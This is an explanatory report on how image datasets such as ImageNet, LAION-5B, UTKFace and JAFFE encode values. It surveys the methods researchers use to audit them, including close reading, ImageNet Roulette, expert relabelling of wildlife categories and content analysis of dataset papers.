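# Values encoded in machine learning image datasets and how to audit them

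## How image datasets are built, and what it means for them to hold values

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, each paired with a label or caption, that researchers use to train and test computer vision models. The simplest of these models, the classifier, assigns a picture to one of a set of categories. Somebody has to decide which categories to use, which pictures to include and which label each picture gets. Some of those decisions involve questions that people disagree about, such as what counts as a healthy meal or modest dress. Scholars who study this often write that datasets and classifiers "encode" or "enact" values. They can mean several different claims by this, which are hard to tell apart without knowing how a dataset is built.

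### From labelled pictures to a score

In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen give the example of a program that tells apples from oranges. To build it, a developer collects thousands of photographs of each fruit and labels them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. If the training goes well, the model can also sort photographs that were not in the collection. People make choices at each of the three layers that Crawford and Paglen describe in any such dataset: the taxonomy, which lists all the categories and orders them in a hierarchy; the individual category, such as "apple"; and the individual labelled picture.

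Developers score the finished model on test pictures kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test pictures on which the model's answer matches the label, and it is only as informative as the pictures and labels are. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cat detector trained and tested only on indoor cats. It can score very well and still miss a cat in a yard. A benchmark is a fixed set of training and test data that many teams share to compare scores.

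### ImageNet

Critics have studied ImageNet more closely than any other benchmark. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students began building it at Princeton University in 2007. They took its list of categories from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller developed at Princeton in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning, such as "auto" and "car", into a "synset", short for synonym set. It arranges the synsets in a tree from general to specific, so "chair" falls under "seat", which falls under "furniture".

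Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), who introduced ImageNet, planned to fill most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. They left out verbs and adjectives, on the idea that nouns name the things a picture can show. This is truer of some nouns than others, since, as Crawford and Paglen point out, "apple" is more concrete than "light", and "light" is more concrete than "health". Using WordNet's list also gave ImageNet nearly 3,000 categories of people, some of them insults.

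For each synset, the group sent the synonyms to several image search engines. These return only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the group added more queries. For "whippet" it also searched "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and it translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average, but only about one web search result in ten showed what the query named.

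Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, sorted the pictures. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the thing defined. Workers judged whether each picture fitted the category, but nobody asked them whether the category made sense.

Workers disagreed more over fine distinctions than over coarse ones. So the group had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each synset, and used those votes to estimate how likely a label was to be correct for a given tally. Two yes votes and no dissent meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. On the remaining pictures, voting continued until the estimate passed a set threshold. Independent checkers went through 80 synsets and found 99.7% of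 the labels correct. All 80 came from the mammal and vehicle branches of the tree, where labels can be checked against facts, so the figure is poor evidence about categories where they can't.

ImageNet started with 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. By autumn 2011 it had grown to 14,197,087 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024). Reported totals vary, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts the number of categories at about 32,000. In 2021 ImageNet's makers replaced the 2011 version with one that lacks most of the person categories.

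When machine learning researchers write "ImageNet", though, they usually mean a much smaller set, the 1,000 categories used in a yearly contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how the organisers picked them. In the first year they drew categories at random, removed by hand the ones that seemed too obscure, and made sure no category contained another. In 2011 they dropped categories like "New Zealand beach" because programs now had to draw a box around the object, and a beach has no clear edge. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. The list has not changed since, and 120 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Only three are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but Luccioni and Crawford report that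 17% of the pictures contain at least one face.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* reproduces the dataset's list of labels. Most look harmless, like the first two, tench and goldfish. But the list also includes abaya, bikini, assault rifle and butcher shop, and people might disagree about what belongs under those labels or what a typical example looks like.

The contest version has 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures for interim checks during development, and 100,000 for the final test. Entrants submitted five ranked guesses for each test picture, and an answer counted as correct if any guess matched the picture's label. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate from around 25% to 16%, which did much to bring neural networks back to the centre of AI research. Researchers still use the benchmark. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers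 and Images* (2026), for example, compared 40 classifiers whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%.

A typical ImageNet classifier assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 categories and answers with the most probable one. The probabilities must add up to one, so it cannot answer "none of these" or "it depends." Benchmark accuracy measures how often its answers match the labels chosen by the people who made the benchmark. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) re-scored one classifier by asking people whether they agreed with its answers, and counted an answer as correct if at least four out of five did. The error rate dropped from 22.69% to 9.47%, so more than half of the answers originally counted as mistakes may have been acceptable.

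### Captions in place of categories

Hand-checked labels are slow to collect and require a list of categories fixed in advance. Around 2021, many developers turned to image-text datasets, which pair web pictures with the text that appeared beside them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained on 400 million such pairs. The researchers searched for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries came mostly from English Wikipedia, but the researchers also added every WordNet synset not already on the list, so WordNet influenced this dataset as well.

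CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns text into a list of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 picture-caption pairs and adjusts both networks so that each picture's numbers lie close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. "Close" means a high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when treated as arrows in space.

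Anyone can then make a classifier by typing phrases. The user writes a list of candidate labels, often in the form "A photo of a" followed by the name. CLIP turns the picture into a vector *u* and each phrase into a vector *v*, and gives phrase *k* the probability

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(u, v_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u, v_j)/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model prefers the best match. With ImageNet's category names as the phrases, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

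The denominator sums over only the phrases the user listed, so the result depends on which other phrases are in the list. Radford and colleagues tested this on 10,000 face photographs. They gave CLIP labels for race and gender and added seven more, including "animal", "thief" and "criminal". Of the faces aged three to nine, 35.0% received a crime-related or non-human label. When the team added the label "child", the share fell to 4.3%. The model had not changed. The children's faces had already matched "child" better, but the first list did not include that word. Radford and colleagues call the choice of labels "class design", and with CLIP each user makes that choice instead of the dataset's maker.

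OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, built a public counterpart from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They collected images with alt-text, the description that web authors attach for screen readers and search engines. They then used CLIP to score the similarity between each image and its text, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, which the group released as captions and web addresses, without the images. Web authors had written the text for their own purposes, and the group selected pairs without annotators' votes, using scores from a model whose own training data outsiders cannot inspect.

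### Value, social bias and accuracy gap

Researchers who first scrutinized datasets mostly looked at their contents and found that minority groups appeared too rarely. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole, 2021) contrasts this with the much smaller body of work on the norms and assumptions built into datasets. Describing those norms and assumptions requires different vocabulary from describing a dataset's contents.

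*What Values Do ImageNet-trained Classifiers Enact?* (Penman, Babu and Raghunathan, 2024) defines a classifier's values as its actions that bear on open questions of significant social concern. To cover datasets as well, this report defines a value as a position on an open social question that a dataset or classifier takes through what it includes, names or recognises. Taking a position means only that the contents or outputs fall on one side of the question, not that the dataset or classifier has opinions. A social bias is a systematic association or treatment that disadvantages or demeans a social group. An accuracy gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on one group and on another.

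Suppose a school installs a camera that sorts pupils' packed lunches into "healthy" and "unhealthy", after training on photographs that a dietitian labelled.

- If the camera agrees with the dietitian on 95% of lunches from rich homes and 80% of lunches from poor homes, it has an accuracy gap.
- If it marks the same sandwich down when it sits in a worn plastic bag, so that poorer children collect more warnings, it has a social bias.
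- If it passes cheese and cold meat and fails rice and beans, while nutritionists are still arguing over fat and starch, it takes a position on what counts as healthy food. That is a value.

Even if better training closed the accuracy gap and removed the social bias, the camera would still favour cheese over beans. It would even count as perfectly accurate, because accuracy is measured by agreement with the dietitian's view. The categories can also overlap. If one immigrant community mostly eats rice and beans, the dietitian's position on food is also a bias against that community.

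*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* defines undesirable biases as learned patterns that conflict with the values of the society in which the model operates. This definition works where the society agrees, but an open question has no agreed standard for a model to violate. This is presumably why Penman and colleagues stress that a classifier's values, unlike social bias, need not be morally loathsome. Their definition also has a weakness, because someone has to judge which questions are open, and people who feel strongly about a question often deny that it is open.

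### Two claims that often run together

Saying that an image dataset holds values can be a historical claim, that the dataset records what its makers thought important, or a claim about behaviour, that a classifier trained on it will itself favour one side of open questions. Writers easily move from one claim to the other, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

The historical claim, about what the makers prioritised, needs documents such as papers, instructions to annotators, drafts and interviews, and ideally some sign of the alternatives they turned down. The organisers deliberately replaced 90 categories with dog breeds and gave their reason, so the list does record a priority, fine-grained recognition, though it doesn't show that they cared more about dogs than about people. The categories of person came with WordNet, so their presence shows that the makers accepted a ready-made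 list, but not that anybody on the team chose or approved of a particular word. Much the same is true of the images the search engines returned. The contents alone are enough to show that a dataset encodes a position, even one that none of its makers held.

Testing the behavioural claim requires running the classifier. In the lunch example, a tester would first show that nutritionists disagree, then photograph meals that each camp calls healthy, on the same plates and in the same light, and compare how often the camera passes each kind. The tester would also have to check that the camera can tell beans from beef, because a failure to recognise the food would not be evidence of a value. Inspecting the training pictures cannot replace this test. Penman and colleagues found that classifier performance does not straightforwardly reflect the proportions of subgroups in the training set. With CLIP,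 the tester also has to vary the list of phrases; otherwise the result may reflect the list rather than the model.

Researchers have approached these claims, and the accuracy gaps beside them, with several kinds of study:

- Close reading, the interpretation of chosen categories, labels and pictures one by one: what does this label assume about the thing or person it names?
- Content analysis, the systematic coding of dataset papers and other documents: what did the makers write that they cared about, and what did they pass over?
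- Tests of trained classifiers on rival sets of pictures: on which side of an open question do the answers fall?
- Provenance research: where did the pictures and labels come from, by what route, and with whose permission?
- Studies of labelling: who picked the words for people, and would other annotators have picked different ones?
- Machine counts: what is in a dataset too large for anyone to look through, and how much of it carries over into models?
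- Accuracy-gap audits: does the model make more mistakes on one group than on another?

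## Close reading of categories, labels and single images

The most direct way to find the assumptions behind a dataset is to read its categories, labels and pictures as closely as a literary critic reads a text. The best-known attempt is the essay *Excavating AI*, which Kate Crawford, then co-director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, and the artist Trevor Paglen put online in September 2019 alongside an exhibition in Milan. They had spent two years looking at hundreds of image collections, some from the 1960s. In the journal version, they call their method an "archeology of datasets", in which the reader catalogues the principles behind the categories and asks which ways of living are treated as normal.

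### Three layers, and an assumption at each

The reader examines the taxonomy first, then individual categories, then individual labelled images. At each level, the reader writes down what someone would have to believe for it to make sense.

UTKFace is a set of more than 20,000 face photographs from the University of Tennessee, each labeled with an age, a gender and a race. Gender is 0 for male or 1 for female, and race is a number from 0 to 4, standing for White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". Accepting the taxonomy means believing that a face shows age, gender and race. Accepting the categories means believing that two genders and five races are enough, and accepting a single gender label means believing that the person's gender is the one a stranger would guess from the photograph.

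Close reading is most reliable here, because anyone can look up the codes and the codes limit what a user can do. A classifier trained on that gender column can only predict one of its two values. Most close readings need more interpretation than this one.

### ImageNet's "person" branch

ImageNet took its hierarchy from WordNet, including some strange placements. Crawford and Paglen found "human body" under "natural object", with male and female as the only sexes beneath it. An outdated word for intersex people was under "bisexual", itself under "sensualist". Since whatever sits below a heading in a hierarchy counts as a case of it, the tree classifies being intersex as a kind of bisexuality and bisexuality as a kind of indulgence. Crawford and Paglen compare it with the US Library of Congress, which until 1972 filed books on gay themes under a heading for abnormal sexual relations that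 also covered sex crimes. The ImageNet placements are some of their best evidence, because reading them takes little interpretation and anyone with a copy of the tree can check them.

Crawford and Paglen's argument from the sizes of the categories seems weaker. Of the 2,833 categories of person they counted, "gal" held the most pictures (1,664), followed by "grandfather" (1,662), "dad" (1,643) and "chief executive officer" (1,614). They see the outlines of a worldview in this ranking, but only fifty pictures separate first place from fourth, and the dataset's makers had aimed for 500 to 1,000 pictures in every category. The totals probably reflect how many search results the workers voted to keep.

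The list had categories for cheerleaders, hairdressers and tennis players, but also for "bad person", "failure", "loser", "hypocrite" and "unskilled person". Most of these are moral judgments, and a category called "loser" makes sense only to somebody who thinks that some people are losers. The list also included "debtor" and "snob", which a photograph can't show. It had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", which Crawford and Paglen remark implies that a promotion would show in a person's face.

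A photo of a child in sunglasses has the label "failure, loser". A photo of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane has the label "snob", and one of a young woman on a beach towel has the label "kleptomaniac". Two readers would probably agree that there is a problem with all three labels.

Another of Crawford and Paglen's examples, a photograph of a small child in dirty, tattered clothes clutching a doll, is less clear. Its label is "toy", and they argue that this reduces the picture to a banality because it leaves out who the child is and where. But the workers who checked the picture only had to say whether it contained the thing in the category's definition. If the category meant playthings, as it presumably did, the label is correct. A reader could still object that the task ignores the child, but that is an objection to the task rather than the label, and another reader might not share it.

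Crawford and Paglen don't explain how they picked their examples, and anyone looking for cruelty among 14 million pictures will find some. A count released two days before the essay, by a team that included two of ImageNet's original makers, helps show how typical the examples are. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed all the person categories (2,832 by their count) and judged 1,593 (56%) unsafe to use as labels. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports that 438 of these are offensive in any context and 1,155 only in some. The second group includes labels for religion and sexual orientation. Outright insults therefore made up about 15% of the list, too many to dismiss as a few unlucky finds. The count covers only category names, so it doesn't show how many pictures match their labels as badly as the sleeping "snob".

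The essay also links these labels to physiognomy, the discredited idea that a face reveals character. On this view, ImageNet rests on the belief that one can recognize a debtor by sight. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the pictures to how they were collected. Search engines in 2009 found pictures mostly by their captions and tags, and the workers agreed only on the most distinctive results. The pictures for "Bahamian", for example, mostly show traditional costumes that Bahamians wear on special occasions. This could happen without anyone believing in physiognomy, so the charge is weak as a claim about the makers' beliefs. But a classifier trained on the pictures will still pick out "debtors" by appearance, and Crawford and Paglen had one built to demonstrate this.

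### ImageNet Roulette

ImageNet Roulette was a website where anyone could upload a photograph. The developer Leif Ryge trained its neural network only on ImageNet's person categories, excluding proper nouns, which left 2,395 categories according to Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*. If the site detected a face, the network labelled it, and the site returned the photograph with a box around the face and the label beside it. Otherwise, the network labelled the whole scene. The site went viral in September 2019, and Axios' *The world through AI's eye* cited Paglen's figure of more than a million visits a day.

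The results were mostly nonsense. In BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works*, the reporter, who has no criminal record, was labelled a "first offender". That label falls under "convict", then "wrongdoer", then "bad person" in the hierarchy. Barber got "psycholinguist" from one upload and a word for a person of no influence from another. BuzzFeed News also noticed that the reporter and his editor, both white, got labels unrelated to race, while many people of colour got only an ethnic label, and sometimes a racist one.

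Paglen Studio's *ImageNet Roulette* describes the project as letting the training set "speak for itself". This description leaves out the work of Ryge and his collaborators, who discarded every object category and built a network that could output only categories of person. Like any ImageNet classifier, it had no "none of these" option. When it labels a stranger a "first offender", this proves that the category exists and that the network rated the stranger's face as closer to that category's pictures than to any other's. The project also proves that ordinary software can turn ImageNet's person branch into a working system for labelling people. Before the project, one could have argued that the labels were unused text in a neglected part of the dataset.

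The site does not prove that any product in use worked this way, and critics said so at once. *Everyday people* (Johnson, 2019) quotes Peter Skomoroch, a former principal data scientist at LinkedIn, who called the site "junk science" and a deliberately broken demo. ImageNet's makers pointed out that researchers rarely used the pictures of people. Barber cites Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, who noted that about 15% of the pictures outside the person branch also have people in them, so a model could learn to connect, say, Black people with "basketball". Such associations are more likely to reach real systems than anything in the person labels.

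The defence that hardly anyone used the person branch has since weakened. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models that developers download and adapt, all trained on the larger ImageNet. According to their table, 62 were trained on versions that still contained the old person categories. Developers normally replace the list of categories when they adapt such a model, so the adapted model doesn't output the insulting labels. Luccioni argues in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that the associations remain in the model, but does not test this.

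The racial pattern is the most serious finding from Roulette, but nobody measured it properly. The evidence consists of results that people chose to post, and people post shocking results more often. A real test would have run a fixed set of faces, matched for pose and lighting, through the network and counted the racial labels for each group. Matching the lighting matters especially because Johnson noticed that dark pictures, whoever was in them, also tended to get racial labels. Crawford and Paglen gave no such count. They said the project had "achieved its aims" and took it offline later that month.

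### The JAFFE dispute

To explain their three layers, Crawford and Paglen use a much smaller collection, the Japanese Female Facial Expression dataset, or JAFFE. It holds 213 photographs of ten Japanese women making seven expressions. Crawford and Paglen state that its purpose is to help machine learning systems recognise emotions in new pictures, and they find assumptions at every layer:

- In the taxonomy, that emotions are things a picture can show, and that a face has a fixed relation to what the person feels, the same for all ten women.
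- In the categories, that the emotions that matter are happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger, and that a "neutral" face exists.
- In the labelled picture, that this woman looks angry, when she is in fact acting angry in a laboratory.

They conclude that all of these are at best open to question.

Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE in 1996 with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba of Kyushu University, disputed almost all of this account, first in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) and then line by line in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021). He writes that they made JAFFE for an experiment on human perception. The team had a mathematical model based on how cells in the visual cortex respond to an image, and they wanted to know whether expressions that were similar according to the model also looked similar to people.

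The volunteers were not models, and nobody coached them. Each got a Japanese word, such as the one for anger, watched her own reflection in a half-mirrored pane and pressed the shutter herself. Sixty other Japanese women then rated every picture on a five-point scale for each of the six emotion words. The experiment used each picture's six average scores instead of its one-word label. According to the README file that comes with the pictures, expressions are "always admixtures of different emotions", and the label records the expression the team had asked for.

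The scores don't support a fixed link between face and feeling either. Lyons and his colleagues checked how often the highest-rated word matched the emotion the volunteer had tried to pose. It matched for 100% of the happy pictures, 80% of the angry ones and 25% of the fearful ones. Guessing would match 17% of the time. In a later study with Japanese and American participants, 82% of the Japanese but only 34% of the Americans saw anger in one of the anger poses.

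Lyons calls the essay's account a straw man. He mainly objects that Crawford and Paglen attribute "implicit" claims to JAFFE without saying what in the dataset implies them. On the number of emotions, for example, Lyons points out in his earlier reply that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whom the essay cites with approval, has run experiments with five expressions and a neutral face, yet nobody concludes from this that she believes in only five emotions.

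Lyons is right about the purpose, and the mistake was easy to avoid, because the paper that introduced JAFFE trains no learning algorithm. The argument from Barrett is also right for experiments. An experimenter can use six emotion words while believing there are many more emotions, but a classifier with six outputs has to assign one of the six labels to every face it processes.

Researchers did go on to train classifiers on JAFFE. In 1997 the computer vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang heard Lyons give a talk and suggested training a neural network on the pictures, which led to a paper that Lyons co-authored. Other groups then adopted JAFFE as a benchmark, to Lyons's surprise, and by 2007 he was warning publicly that classifying expressions was not the same problem as recognising emotions. He also grants that a user who hasn't read the README might mistake the labels for emotions. Crawford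 and Paglen's list is therefore a fairly good description of what someone must assume to build an emotion detector from JAFFE, but a poor description of what its makers assumed. The documentation would even have helped their case, because the figures on fear and on American viewers are better evidence against a universal link between face and feeling than anything in their discussion of the set.

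Lyons also objects on behalf of the women in the pictures, who had agreed to the use of their faces in non-commercial scientific research. The essay criticised other researchers for using people's photographs without asking them, but the pair showed more than a hundred of these photographs in *Training Humans*, at the Fondazione Prada in Milan, from September 2019 to February 2020. They used them again in *Making Faces*, part of a Prada fashion event at a Paris restaurant. Visitors posted photographs of the displays, and Getty Images offered one for sale that showed the recognisable face of a volunteer who had since become a university dean. Lyons persuaded Getty to withdraw it but could not get every copy taken down.

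Two replies to this are on record, and neither is strong. The Fondazione Prada wrote to Lyons that the exhibitions counted as non-commercial scientific research, although visitors had to buy tickets and the museum sold a catalogue. Crawford said in an interview that anyone who recognised a face could ask to have it removed. Lyons answers that consent has to come first, which is surely correct. The women were in Japan, or at least not in the gallery, and most would never have known that their faces were on display.

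The pair have said little about the substance of Lyons's criticisms. *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* (Lyons, 2021) gives his side of the dispute. Lyons reports that they answered his first emails without addressing his concerns, and that in September 2021 Paglen posted two tweets that called him a harasser and a phrenologist and accused him of trying to shut down criticism of training data.

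The journal *AI & Society* published the essay in June 2021, and its publisher opened an investigation after Lyons complained. The investigation led to *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021). According to this notice, the editor removed a figure over copyright and consent, and the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose is also gone. Crawford and Paglen's own clarifications concern other pictures and captions. The JAFFE sentence remained in the web version of the essay.

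This shows that close reading can harm the people it is meant to defend, because the natural way to prove a point about a picture is to show it. A critic can often describe the picture instead, or cover the face, as Crawford and Paglen did with the ImageNet photographs in their essay. None of this makes their reading of other datasets wrong.

### Ferrets, jays and fish

A reader can check what JAFFE was for in a README file, but no document can settle whether a stranger is a snob. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) applied the same kind of scrutiny to images of wild animals, which usually do have a correct label. Wild animals make up 269 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's contest version, and no wildlife expert had helped to choose or check those categories.

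The two recruited 20 specialists, at about $50 an hour, and divided the animals among them by field. The specialists looked at all 13,450 validation pictures in the 269 categories. For each category, they judged whether its name clearly defined a species or group and whether it overlapped with another category. For each picture, they judged whether the label was right, whether people or other animals were present, whether the animal was real, and whether the picture was a collage or too blurry to judge.

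They found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In five categories, more than 90% were wrong. The black-footed ferret is an endangered species that few people ever see, and 48 of its 50 pictures were wrong, nearly all of them showing pet ferrets indoors. For the kit fox, 92% of the pictures were wrong, mostly because "kit" is also a word for any young fox and the pictures showed the young of other species. These error rates seem inconsistent with the 99.7% accuracy that ImageNet's makers reported in 2009 for a sample that included mammals. The two checks looked at different pictures, but a checker without training could easily have accepted a pet ferret as a black-footed ferret.

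The specialists also judged 11.5% of the categories unclear and found that 11.9% overlapped with another. For instance, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate categories, but a meerkat is a mongoose. The contest's organisers had meant to rule out such overlaps.

Luccioni and Rolnick find values in the choice of animals and in how the pictures show them, whereas a wrong label may only be an error. Of the 25 bird categories that name a single species, 60% live in the United States, which has 8.4% of the world's bird species. The bald eagle, the American national bird, is the only one of sixty eagle species on the list. "Jay" could mean any of 49 species, but 62% of its pictures show the blue jay of North America. There are 93 categories for mammals and 27 for insects, although scientists know of about six thousand mammal species and a million insect species.

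Whether this choice of categories takes a position on an open question depends on the standard used to judge it. If categories should follow the number of species, insect categories ought to outnumber mammal categories by more than a hundred to one, which hardly anyone would want in a program for sorting photographs. The preference for American birds is harder to defend, at least in a benchmark that researchers use worldwide.

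Images can reflect a contested view of a subject even when the label, such as "tench", looks harmless. Across ImageNet's categories for tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar, 61.6% of the pictures include people, and the typical scene is an angler holding up the catch. The hartebeest, an African antelope, often appears dead beside the person who shot it. People disagree about whether such animals are primarily game or wildlife, and these pictures present them as game. No one at ImageNet need have intended this, because anglers photograph their catch and search engines return what people photograph.

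### Would another reader find the same?

The specialists worked separately, so Luccioni and Rolnick could measure how far they agreed. They used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the amount of disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the amount to expect if people answered at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. The average was 0.72, which Luccioni and Rolnick call high. It is still well short of 1, for trained people answering questions as plain as whether the animal is a crane. Ties counted in favour of the existing label, so the true error rate may be a little higher. One of the two groups of birds had a single annotator, and nobody to disagree with.

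The figure of 0.72 covers only the yes-or-no questions. The step from "few insects" to "cultural bias" was the two authors' own interpretation, and no second team repeated it. Crawford and Paglen give no measure of agreement, though one would not be hard to get. Two readers could each write down the assumption they see at every layer for the same fifty categories, then compare notes. They would probably agree about "loser" and the two-value gender column but disagree about "toy".

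They would also need to draw the fifty at random. A hand-picked example proves that something is in a dataset, and sometimes one example is enough, since a slur in a published list of labels is a fault even if every other label is harmless. But it doesn't show how common the fault is. Luccioni and Rolnick avoid this problem by checking every validation picture in a defined part of the dataset. Another way to avoid it is to make claims about whole categories. In their reading of the repaired ImageNet, Luccioni and Crawford write that "rapper" contains only pictures of Black men. A single counterexample would refute that, so anyone with the dataset can check it in minutes.

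Counting still requires close reading. Someone had to notice the anglers before there was a reason to ask twenty people to record whether the picture included a human.

Lyons draws a simpler lesson from the JAFFE affair: critics should read the documentation and write to the makers before publishing, because the makers know things that can't be learned from the dataset itself. Yang and colleagues mention, for example, that in 2009 the ImageNet team removed every synset whose dictionary definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur". The insults that Crawford and Paglen found had been missed by this filter. Someone who read only the finished list would think its makers were indifferent, when they had used a crude filter and not checked the list again.

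Makers also have reputations to protect, and they can't speak for everyone who later uses their work. Lyons knows what JAFFE was for, but not what every laboratory that downloaded it was trying to build. Paglen told Barber that the people who build the largest datasets "seem to have had no idea what's in them". If so, asking them about one odd category will not get a useful answer, and their notes from building the dataset are a better source.

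## Analysis of the papers and histories behind datasets

Few teams publish their working notes, but most publish a paper introducing their dataset, and many add a website, terms of use or slides from a talk. Researchers usually rely on these documents for historical claims about what a dataset's makers thought important. They have studied them by coding many papers with the same questions, by tracing the history of a single dataset, and by comparing a handful of benchmarks step by step. All three approaches rely heavily on what the makers left out, which is harder to interpret than what they wrote.

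### Coding 114 papers

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) gathered a corpus of about 500 computer vision datasets and analysed the publications behind 114 of them. They used content analysis, in which coders answer the same questions about every document and record the answers in a table. The questions and the rules for answering them are in a public document, *Codebook Genealogies of Data Content Analysis*.

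The sample consisted of 14 datasets with more than 4,000 citations and random draws of 42 datasets of faces, 22 of bodies and 36 of other things. More than half of the sample therefore shows faces or bodies. This suits a study of how dataset makers treat people, but percentages for the whole sample would not describe image datasets in general.

For each dataset, coders read the paper and any website or contract they can find, and fill in a table. Some columns take a fixed answer, usually "Yes", "No" or "N/A". In others, coders paste the dataset makers' own words, which the researchers later search for recurring themes.

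Some of the rules are strict. Coders may enter "Yes" for consent only if the makers used the word "consent". Calling people "participants" or photographing them in a studio is not enough. Payment counts only if it went to the people in the pictures, not to the copyright owners. Strict rules help coders agree, but they also limit what an answer means. The consent column records whether makers wrote about consent, not whether they obtained it. For example, the women in JAFFE agreed to the scientific use of their photographs, but the coder would have had to enter "No" if a paper had described them only as participants.

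Other questions leave more to the coder. According to the codebook, it is often unclear whether the dataset or something else is a paper's main contribution, and the coder may have to judge. Coders checked each other's work, but the team did not report an agreement score like the one Luccioni and Rolnick calculated for their wildlife experts. The team released the corpus and the coded answers as the *Computer Vision Values Dataset* (2021), so others could recode part of the sample and calculate one.

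### One passage, coded step by step

One example in the codebook is the abstract for INRIA Pedestrian, a set of photographs for training programs to detect people. The makers first describe how they tested each stage of a new detection method. They report that the method works almost perfectly on an older collection, the MIT pedestrian database, so they built a harder one with more than 1,800 "annotated human images" and "a large range of pose variations and backgrounds".

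The codebook itself gives "a method" as this paper's main contribution. The other answers below come from applying its rules to the abstract.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dataset the main contribution? | No, a method is | The makers built the dataset to test the method |
| What motivated the dataset? | Paste the sentence | The older dataset had become too easy |
| Which earlier datasets do the makers compare it with? | MIT pedestrian database | They name it |
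| Does it contain real people? | Yes | "human images" |
| Do the makers describe the people's demographics? | No | They describe only poses and backgrounds |
| Do they give any source for the pictures? | No | They name none |
| Did the pictures come from public websites? | N/A | The rule for cases where the makers give no source |
| Do they state that the people consented? | No | The word is missing, and "N/A" is only for datasets without people |

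The answers about demographics, source and consent are provisional. A coder would have to search the full paper, the website and the terms of use before entering them.

Two careful readers should produce nearly the same table, but they might disagree at the next step, when they compare the pasted motive with motives from other papers and name what these have in common. One reader could classify this motive as a preference for models over data, since the dataset exists only because a model had become too good for the previous one. Another could use the same table to classify it as rigour, since a test that everyone passes is useless. Scheuerman and colleagues' conclusions about values depend on this kind of interpretation, so they are less certain than the yes-or-no answers.

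### Four favoured values and four neglected ones

Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that dataset makers prioritize efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over positionality, and work on models over work on data.

Dataset makers write at length about collecting and labelling pictures quickly and cheaply, and much less about consent, pay or ethical review, which is evidence that they value efficiency over care. ImageNet fits this pattern. Hanna and colleagues report that Fei-Fei Li later described writing scripts that got around websites' safeguards against bulk downloading. Of the four pairs of values, efficiency over care has the firmest support, because the codebook has a separate question for nearly every element of care: consent, the right to withdraw, privacy, payment and review by an ethics board.

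The study uses "universality" to mean the ambition to cover the visual world in general, rather than one place or use. Li wanted ImageNet to "map out the entire world of objects", and Luccioni and Rolnick's count of its American birds shows how far short of that goal such a project can fall. Still, researchers who want to compare methods have a good reason not to tie a benchmark to a single use. The criticism is stronger when developers assume that a general dataset fits the particular place where their product will run.

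Positionality is the idea that people's backgrounds affect what they see, and that researchers should therefore describe who they and their annotators are. Coders looked for any mention of the annotators' gender, age, ethnicity or race. *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments* (Smits and Wevers, 2022) quotes an example of the opposite attitude from the makers of PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 categories. They took their pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and reasoned that, because no vision researcher had taken or selected them, the result was a "very unbiased dataset". This guards against researchers picking pictures that suit their own methods, but Flickr's users also choose what to photograph, and they don't represent humanity as a whole.

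Positionality matters more for some labels than for others. An annotator's background will rarely affect whether they label an object a bicycle, but it could easily affect whether they label a person "professional".

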